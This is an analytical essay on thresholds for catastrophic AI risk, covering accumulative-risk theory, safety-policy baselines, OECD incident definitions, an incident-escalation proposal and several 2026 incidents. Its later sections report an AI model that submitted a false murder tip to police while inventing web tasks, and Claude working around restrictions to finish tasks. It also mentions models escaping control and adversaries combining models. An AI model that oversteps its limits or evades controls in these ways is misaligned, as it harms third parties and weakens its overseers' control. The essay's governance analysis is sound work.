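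The scenario illustrates well how one problem can make another harder to solve, since a blackout is more dangerous when nobody believes official announcements. It is a weaker illustration of the claim that small harms are enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Kasirzadeh says that a modest shock could bring down a sufficiently fragile society. But an attack that blacks out parts of three continents is enormous, and would far exceed the damage threshold in California's law even if society were not fragile. Several of the background conditions, such as the private development of deadlier pathogens, would also exceed any sensible local limit. A stricter test of the hypothesis would start with a week-long blackout in one country and explain how it led to a worldwide collapse.

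The scenario also doesn't prove that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh describes recovery as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility. Sienicki and Sienicki's standard for collapse would still require an explanation of why the survivors could never rebuild. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that isn't existential, and the scenario supports that version much better.

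### The point at which a society stops recovering

The hypothesis depends on critical thresholds, which differ from the harm thresholds that legislators and companies choose. A critical threshold is the point beyond which a small additional shock produces a sudden, large change in a society or network. Kasirzadeh compares it to a glass that shatters under increasing pressure. A legislature can lower its harm threshold from 100 deaths to 50, but the amount of disruption a power grid can survive is a property of the grid.

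Nobody knows where these points lie for AI. Kasirzadeh leaves their values open and suggests estimating them from risk assessments, historical trends, expert views from different fields and regular monitoring. This makes it hard to derive local limits from the critical threshold. In the repair crew example, a regulator who knew that the crews could fix ten failures a day could cut each industry's allowance to 1.6. Without that figure, the regulator cannot tell whether an allowance of two is safe.

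One of two objections Kasirzadeh considers is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or permanently losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than earlier civilizations were, so a collapse in one region can quickly affect the rest, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Interconnection also helps countries cope with disaster, since one that loses its harvest can buy food from another, which an isolated ancient city could not do.

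The other objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to predict anything, and so is useless for preventing catastrophes. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it is realistic and shows where to look for early warning signs. But a realistic account can still be impossible to test, and Kasirzadeh lists how to identify warning signs among the open questions. The paper contains no simulations, though Kasirzadeh recommends building some as a next step. Until researchers do, the claim that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible than the decisive one seems fair, but it is little help in estimating how likely either is.

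The recommendations for governments do not depend on settling that question. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes centralized controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor each sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. A hospital regulator and an electricity regulator might each see a tolerable number of AI failures and learn only by comparing records that both sectors had more failures in the same weeks. Sharing records would cost little and be useful even if the danger fell well short of existential.

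### Perrier's model of sudden jumps

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, offers a mathematical version of the critical threshold. A single number, α, stands for whatever pushes an AI system towards danger, such as its computing power or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical value, α_c, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, Perrier assumes that the system jumps to a very different state, x, and that the loss Y rises with x:

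Y = 0 if α < α_c, and Y = g(x) if α ≥ α_c.

Because α varies at random, it sometimes crosses the critical value. Perrier wants to know when this produces a heavy-tailed pattern of losses, in which extreme events are rare but still frequent enough to account for much of the total harm. The main result is

P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) is how far α must go past the critical value to cause a loss greater than y. Perrier assumes that η(y) shrinks towards zero as y gets larger. In that case, the chance of an enormous loss would be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold at all.

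However, the formula Perrier then derives for η(y) is proportional to a positive power of y, so η(y) grows with y. A bigger loss requires α to go further past the threshold, and a slight crossing may cause only a slight loss. The two results conflict, and the claim that crossing the threshold is nearly equivalent to an extreme loss doesn't follow from the formula.

The heavy tail in the losses also depends on Perrier's assumption that α has a heavy tail. In the paper's working example, x grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold. If the loss grows with the square of x, it is proportional to that distance, so any heavy tail in the loss comes from α. Suppose the loss equals the distance, and the distance averages 1 once α has crossed the threshold. If the distance follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, a crossing has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing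 a loss above 10 and about a 1 in 485 million chance of causing one above 20. With a heavy-tailed distribution of the kind Perrier uses and the same average, the chances could be 1 in 121 and 1 in 441.

Perrier uses no data from AI systems and says that what α would represent is a matter of debate, so we can't use the model to determine whether losses from AI have a heavy tail. Even so, if researchers ever find a number that corresponds to α in a real system, keeping it well below the critical value would limit the chance of every loss in the model, large or small, because none can occur unless α crosses that value.

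### Models that are safe alone and harmful together

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed experimentally that people with harmful aims can succeed much more often by using models together than by using any one of them, even when each is safe by itself.

Companies test their models one at a time, but Kasirzadeh warns in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) that each model in a family could fall below a company's threshold for catastrophic risk while the family as a whole exceeds it. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when other people connect it to new software or give it more computing power for each problem.

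Kasirzadeh's main target was the first version of Anthropic's safety policy, which counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. Suppose that either of two models could have given a group of attackers the help they needed. Read literally, the definition would exclude their attack, because without the model they used, they would have carried it out with the other.

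*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in liability law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for the death. California's phrase "materially contribute" could work the same way for AI, since several models can contribute to one harm.

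A separate problem with Anthropic's old definition was the word "directly", which excluded catastrophes that AI causes indirectly. Kasirzadeh's example is an international race to build advanced AI that makes war more likely. If a war followed, no model would have directly caused it, but AI would be an important part of the explanation. AI could also cause harm indirectly through misinformation that gradually destroys trust in democratic institutions, or through extra energy use that worsens climate change. Anthropic has since replaced the definition, but the problem remains for any company that assesses its models one by one.

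Testing models in combination would help with only part of the problem. Twenty models make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and a developer can't control how its rivals design theirs. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers build simulators to predict how models interact, along with tools for tracing long chains of causes, but acknowledges the limits of both and warns against relying on a simulator as the only safeguard. The evidence for indirect causes consists of plausible stories, and it is hard to see how a company could test a model's effect on the chance of a war.

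### Many developers, each adding a little

The total risk grows with each new developer, even if every developer stays within its own limit. Williams and colleagues point out that the danger can also compound, because models that escaped human control might exchange code or strategies.

Anthropic justified a major change to its safety policy in February 2026 by pointing to the number of AI developers. The old policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the public should care about the total risk from all developers, which no single company can control. If a careful company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic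 says this situation had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry-wide standards alone. For AI that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic says it will extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing a model.

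Anthropic promises to match or exceed the protection of rivals with comparably advanced models, and to delay its own models until it can, if it has strong evidence that all of those rivals can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It would prefer that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, probably through national regulation, and that countries coordinate their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

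Anthropic is right that a limit on one company cannot cap the total risk, but that doesn't mean a company should relax its own limit. Suppose three developers each create an independent 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, for a total of just under 3%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to about 2%, unless its absence raises the combined risk from the other two by roughly one percentage point. Anthropic's case depends on such effects, including lost safety research and influence over policy. They may be real, but the company doesn't estimate them in its own policy.

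Every developer can also make this argument. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies considered their competitors' expected models when estimating risk, each might behave recklessly because it expected the others to. Several companies can each believe they are the most responsible in the industry, and that belief gives each of them a reason to keep going.

### Does the change weaken commitments?

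Williams and Freund give a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, but write in a personal capacity. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They think this makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and would have attracted more attention than a published report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptably high but defended its decision to proceed.

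They became more positive after studying the details. The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. From the start, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it broadened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

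Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about real constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections and now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally.

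Williams and Freund's largest remaining worry is that some other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Anthropic also still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Williams and Freund add that a company which blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, the obvious solution to such a problem.

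Their case for honesty is persuasive as far as trust is concerned. But a candid report does not by itself reduce the risk it describes. The total risk will fall only if someone with power over several developers reads the report and acts on it.

### Measuring each model against its rivals

Total risk can also rise because companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" beyond that of existing, similarly effective tools.

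*MARIA* (2025), a proposal for assessing AI systems that replace existing processes, compares the risks of the two because organizations often lack the data to calculate the absolute risk of either. A hospital may not know how many diagnoses its doctors get wrong, but it can still compare diagnostic software with the doctors on the same patients. This kind of comparison works less well for entirely new dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models and then calculates how much the models add, but it notes that loss of control over AI has no such baseline.

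Each new model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. This can happen when developers measure risk against a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available, rather than a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023. Alaga and Chen (2025) draw this distinction in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

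Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 100 in a million before modern AI, and a developer may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10%. Each new model raises the risk by the full 10% and then becomes part of the baseline for the next.

| Releases so far | Yearly risk, per million | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
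| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |
| 20 | 673 | 10% | 573% |

Every release passes the test, but after 20 releases the risk is nearly seven times what it was at the start. A rule against any model that took the risk above twice the pre-AI level would block the eighth release. Stating the allowance for each release as an absolute amount slows the rise but doesn't stop it. With an allowance of 10 in a million, the risk would still triple after 20 releases.

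Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could make overall risk grow exponentially. They are most concerned about models with published weights. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded, so a baseline raised by a model with published weights is hard to lower again.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, after the fable of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. They note that European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. But that rule can only hold safety steady or improve it, because the standard is the safest technology available. If a developer instead compares its model with the most dangerous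 one available, safety can decline.

The largest companies mostly use fixed baselines for their capability thresholds, but some still allow comparisons with rivals when deciding how much protection a model needs. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organizations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The reasoning is that if a dangerous model is already available without safeguards, strict safeguards on a similar one achieve little.

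For deliberate misuse, this is true only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can switch to it easily and would gain nothing from using both models. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold, and the experiments on combinations of models suggest that attackers can gain from using both. The reasoning is weaker still for accidents, because the harm depends on how many people use a model. If a chatbot with 10 million users gives dangerous advice to suicidal people, and a rival with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, 11 times as many people are exposed. A developer would also have to judge its rival's safeguards from the outside, and companies struggle to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

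Marginal risk can be misleading when the total risk is high. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that because there are only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagreed, and gave an example in which three developers together create a risk of about 89% but the third adds less than three percentage points, because the other two would probably have caused the disaster anyway. If the three are alike, the same is true of each, and a rule that allowed any developer to add up to three points would permit all of them to continue.

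Anthropic's current policy offers some protection against this. If the company believes the industry's absolute risk is high, and defends a decision to proceed partly by comparing itself with others, it must explain the comparison, the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company must also acknowledge in its reports any significant absolute risk from its models, even if its share of the total is small.

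There is little evidence that marginal risk has already driven up the total. The series in the table is only a calculation, and Alaga and Chen describe a danger that could follow from a shift towards post-AI baselines. A gradual rise would also be hard to detect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025) reports that developers' differing methods make it hard to understand the overall risk or how much each company contributes to it.

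Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A fixed baseline would at least show a rise like the one in the table. But each company would still see mainly the risk from its own models, so a regulator or another outside body would have to add up the figures and decide when the total was too high.

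## Judging real incidents: when a local failure counts as more than local

Regulators can add up only reported harms, so they need rules for which events to report and how seriously to take each one. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its members on economic policy, has published definitions for countries to share. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) drew on a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks.

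### Incidents, serious incidents and disasters

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. If an AI system recommended a wrong dose that made one patient ill for a day, that would qualify.

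Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that involves a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm of the other kinds. Their definition closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, but they let each country decide what "serious" means. They also allow smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, which California's single-incident clause does not.

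An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". This wording comes from the United Nations and the Red Cross, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Suppose a faulty dosing system leaves 40 patients needing intensive care overnight. A city with 400 intensive care beds might manage, but an island with six would have to fly most of the patients elsewhere. Only the island clearly has a disaster, even though the loss is the same in both places.

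The OECD's disaster threshold is local because it depends on a community's capacity to cope. This differs from a threshold based on intolerable harm, since a hospital may find one patient's death intolerable but still cope with it easily. Capacity depends on beds, repair crews and money, not on what people are willing to accept. The OECD's threshold is closer to Baum and Handoh's definition of a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system. Exceeded capacity is easier to identify in a community than in humanity as a whole, because a community that can't cope usually asks outsiders for help, which humanity can't do.

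Measuring disasters this way shows where help is needed but is a poor guide to how much harm an AI developer has caused. A rich country could lose more people than a poor one without its losses counting as a disaster. The words "may test" also make the threshold vague, since 40 sudden emergencies would test the city's hospitals too.

The OECD uses a separate term, "AI hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses. Others count near misses as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) does so in its working definition, and notes that no consensus on the term had emerged by July 2025.

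### When an incident needs an international response

A disaster on one island may require only aid from other countries, while a minor fault in widely used software may need a response from dozens of governments. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for distinguishing such cases. Assessors apply the criteria in order, then escalate the incident to international coordination, send other countries an alert, or discard it. National authorities can still act on a discarded case.

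Assessors first ask whether AI was part of the cause, and record how confident they are. If their confidence is low, they keep the case open while they look for more evidence. They then check whether the incident falls in an excluded field, such as military use. Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions, but some existing laws have them.

Three kinds of event lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt:

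- an AI system gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone steals the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.

International health rules similarly require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. The argument for acting early is that a developer may notice a theft but never see the resulting harm, which happens outside its systems.

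If none of these triggers applies, assessors look for related incidents. They group incidents that share a technical cause, such as the same model, and occur within about 30 days of each other. The period is about 60 days for incidents in a shared setting, such as companion chatbots, and 90 days for similar behavior in different models. If an AI agent broke into 40 hospitals in a week, assessors would add up the harm without deciding whether it was one attack or 40. But if a fault injured someone every four months, the incidents would always be too far apart to group. By comparison, an EU regulation on digital failures in finance uses a period of six months.

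The next step is to rate the harm, or the combined harm of the group, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. A score of 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.

Less severe incidents can still qualify because of how they spread. Assessors escalate an incident if they confirm harm in at least two countries. If the harm is in one country but still spreading, they trace its path. It may spread because many products depend on the same faulty model, because other people can copy a harmful ability, or because interactions between AI systems and users make it grow. If the path crosses a border, assessors escalate the incident when containing the harm requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and send an alert when neither is true.

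This part of the proposal sets no minimum severity for harm in two countries, so one mild stomach upset in France and another in Belgium would be enough. In a shorter description, Gomez and colleagues require both severe harm and cross-border spread, which would avoid that problem but exclude a severe disaster confined to one country. Assessors also have to ask whether the affected country can respond by itself, but the written rule doesn't specify how to use the answer.

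### Harm that nobody can undo

An incident that has stopped spreading can still count as more than local if it leaves permanent damage with consequences for other countries. Assessors ask whether anyone can complete four stages of recovery: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing it, and restoring the society around it. For example, if false articles have corrupted a model's training data, its developer can block the websites that published them but may have to retrain the model, and the public's trust may never return.

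At each stage, assessors estimate D, the fraction of the change that nobody can reverse. D is 0 if recovery is complete and 1 if it is impossible. If control is lost for good, D is automatically 1 at the later stages. Gomez and colleagues relate D to the overall damage, I, with the formula

I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ,

where C is the cost to each affected person or organization, N is how many there are, and Cᵣ is the cost of reaching a new working state. If a failure costs 1,000 clinics $10,000 each, 30% of the change is permanent and the new state costs $2 million to reach, the total is $5 million. If D could be as high as 0.8, it is $10 million.

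The formula is only background. For the first decision, assessors use the highest value of D that fits the early evidence, then revise it later. This reasoning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that it is worth giving something up to keep options open when damage may be permanent and its consequences are uncertain. An assessor who dismisses a case too early may lose the chance to act on better information.

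D measures permanence but not importance. A deleted holiday photo has a D of 1 if no other copy exists, which is why the test also requires consequences in other countries. As with the OECD's disaster definition, judgments of D can depend on a country's wealth. Gomez and colleagues treat damage as irreversible if repairing it would be too expensive to be feasible, and they acknowledge that a rich country might consider a recovery feasible when a poorer one would not.

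### Ten trial cases

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details to see when the results changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to a discard.

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. In one such event, state-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Gomez and colleagues escalated this case immediately, although none of their three immediate triggers mentions hacking. It would have qualified anyway because of its spread. They also sent an alert about an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers took under three minutes to get in and reach about 1.5 million login tokens, but reported the flaw before it did much damage.

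The decisions to discard cases are less convincing. One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody knew whether AI had been involved, so the rule on low confidence should have kept the case open. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. Gomez and colleagues discarded it as military even though they propose no military exclusion, and they estimated that it would have been the most severe of the ten. They suggest at least recording such cases or referring them to another body.

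The third was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account over violent activity but had not told the police, because the activity did not meet its internal threshold for a credible and imminent threat. AI did not cause the shooting in the sense the criteria require, but the company might have been able to give a warning. A test that first requires AI to have caused the harm will miss failures like this one.

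### Thresholds that were hard to apply

The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm. In one trial case, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Another case concerned ChatGPT users in distress. OpenAI had reported that about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the signs, and it is usually impossible to know what would have happened to any one user without the chatbot.

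Both cases scored 3 in several categories but never 4 in any. The presence of children among the victims did not raise the score for the images. Gomez and colleagues contradict themselves about why they escalated the two cases. In one place they cite the combined severity of many small harms, and in another they say the only reason was the spread across borders. The second explanation fits the scores, because the scale has no way to combine categories.

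Legal thresholds caused different problems. The AI Act counts breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but to apply this quickly, an assessor would need a list of those obligations, a test for each, and signs of a breach that a developer could observe. The two figures in California's SB 53 are much easier to check, but a data breach that caused 10,000 people documented psychological harm could fall below both.

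Some harms have no clear start or end. If a chatbot used worldwide is always harming a small share of its users, the harm is always spreading across borders, so assessors would have to either escalate it permanently or ignore it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators copy banks, which monitor fraud continually and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. Regulators would respond to an abnormal rise in the harm.

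The choice between counting people and measuring a rate would matter here too. If ChatGPT gained a fifth more users and the share in distress stayed at 0.07%, the number of people in distress would rise from 500,000 to 600,000. A tolerance can also make the existing level of harm look acceptable when nobody has agreed that it is. At present, each developer in effect sets its own baseline.

### Three events of autumn 2026

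Three events that made news between October and November 2026 show how much the choice of definition matters.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and said that this and similar cases had minimal impact.

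On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

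Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage, but the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

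| Definition | False police tip | PHP flaws | November outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global threshold | No. Nobody died | No. The confirmed attacks were on decoys | No. The disruption was far from mass death or lasting collapse |
| SB 53 | No. There were no casualties, and false reports are not on the list of conduct | No. Nobody reported damage near $1 billion | No. There is no evidence that a model attacked anything or evaded control |
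| OECD | Hazard. The tip could have misled a murder investigation | Hazard, or an incident if the limits on access count as harm | Possibly an incident at the NSA. The other outages have no known AI cause |
| Escalation proposal | Probably discard. The averted harm was unlikely to be severe | Alert, or escalate if the limits on access count as harm in two countries | Discard those without an AI cause. The NSA case depends on its severity and on any exclusion for national security |
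| Local threshold | Yes, if the police will not accept any invented evidence. No, if an investigation has to suffer | No, for a website that limited access and lost no data | Perhaps, for an airline that could not fly, but with no known AI cause |

Every event gets the same result under the global threshold and SB 53, so neither helps to rank the events. This isn't a problem, because both are meant for much larger disasters. SB 53 also covers future risk, and a company whose model can find flaws like those in PHP may still have to consider whether the model could exploit them without supervision.

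### Why the definitions disagree

Much of the disagreement is about cause. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" could cover the NSA outage, where AI found flaws, staff hurried to fix them, and the fixes apparently broke something. By the same reasoning, the researchers who audited PHP indirectly caused the BBC to limit access to its site. The flaws existed before AI found them, though, and criminals might otherwise have found them first. A definition that counts the disruption but not the attacks prevented will make useful security work look harmful. This does little damage if incidents are only recorded in a database, but penalties based on such a definition would be unfair.

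The false tip had a much clearer cause, but the law does not easily assign responsibility for it. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* notes that Pennsylvania makes it a crime for "a person" to knowingly give the police a false report. SB 53's rule on deceptive models would not apply, because this model misled the police rather than its developer.

For near misses, why nothing happened matters as much as what could have happened. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam. If a filter recognized it as automated, the safeguard worked. But if the filter caught it by chance, the next tip might reach a detective, who then questions an innocent person. Gomez and colleagues say their criteria don't yet distinguish these cases. They would send an alert only if the averted harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers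 or countries. The PHP flaws fit those conditions much better than the tip does.

None of the severity thresholds covers slow detection, which the police called "unacceptable" in the Philadelphia incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the department. A 72-hour reporting limit like New York's, had it applied, would have shortened that 81-day delay by at most six days, while better monitoring could have shortened it by far more.

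Outsiders had little chance of finding the tip sooner. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* that the OECD's incident monitor collects its cases from news reports. No news reports of this case appeared until October. They propose 29 standard items for incident reports, seven of them mandatory, and plan to let the public submit cases. This would make reports easier to compare, but the public cannot submit an incident that only the developer could have noticed. Developers are not always the best placed to notice incidents, however. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

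Slow detection also hides patterns among incidents. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. Several minor cases with this cause might together justify more concern than any one of them alone, but only after someone has found them all.

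Finally, the definitions differ on harm spread across many victims. Suppose criminals had used the PHP flaws to take $1,000 from each of two million website owners. Few owners would have called their own loss catastrophic, but the total would have been $2 billion. The OECD could count the thefts as one series of events, and Gomez and colleagues would group them by their shared technical cause. Under SB 53, a court might not treat them as a single incident, even if a model had carried them out unsupervised.

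The November outages can be grouped as one large failure only if they share a cause. They came within a week of each other and together disrupted banking, office work and air travel, but officials have linked only the NSA's outage to AI, through the patching. Unless investigators find the same cause behind the others, adding the grounded flights to an AI damage total would be a mistake.
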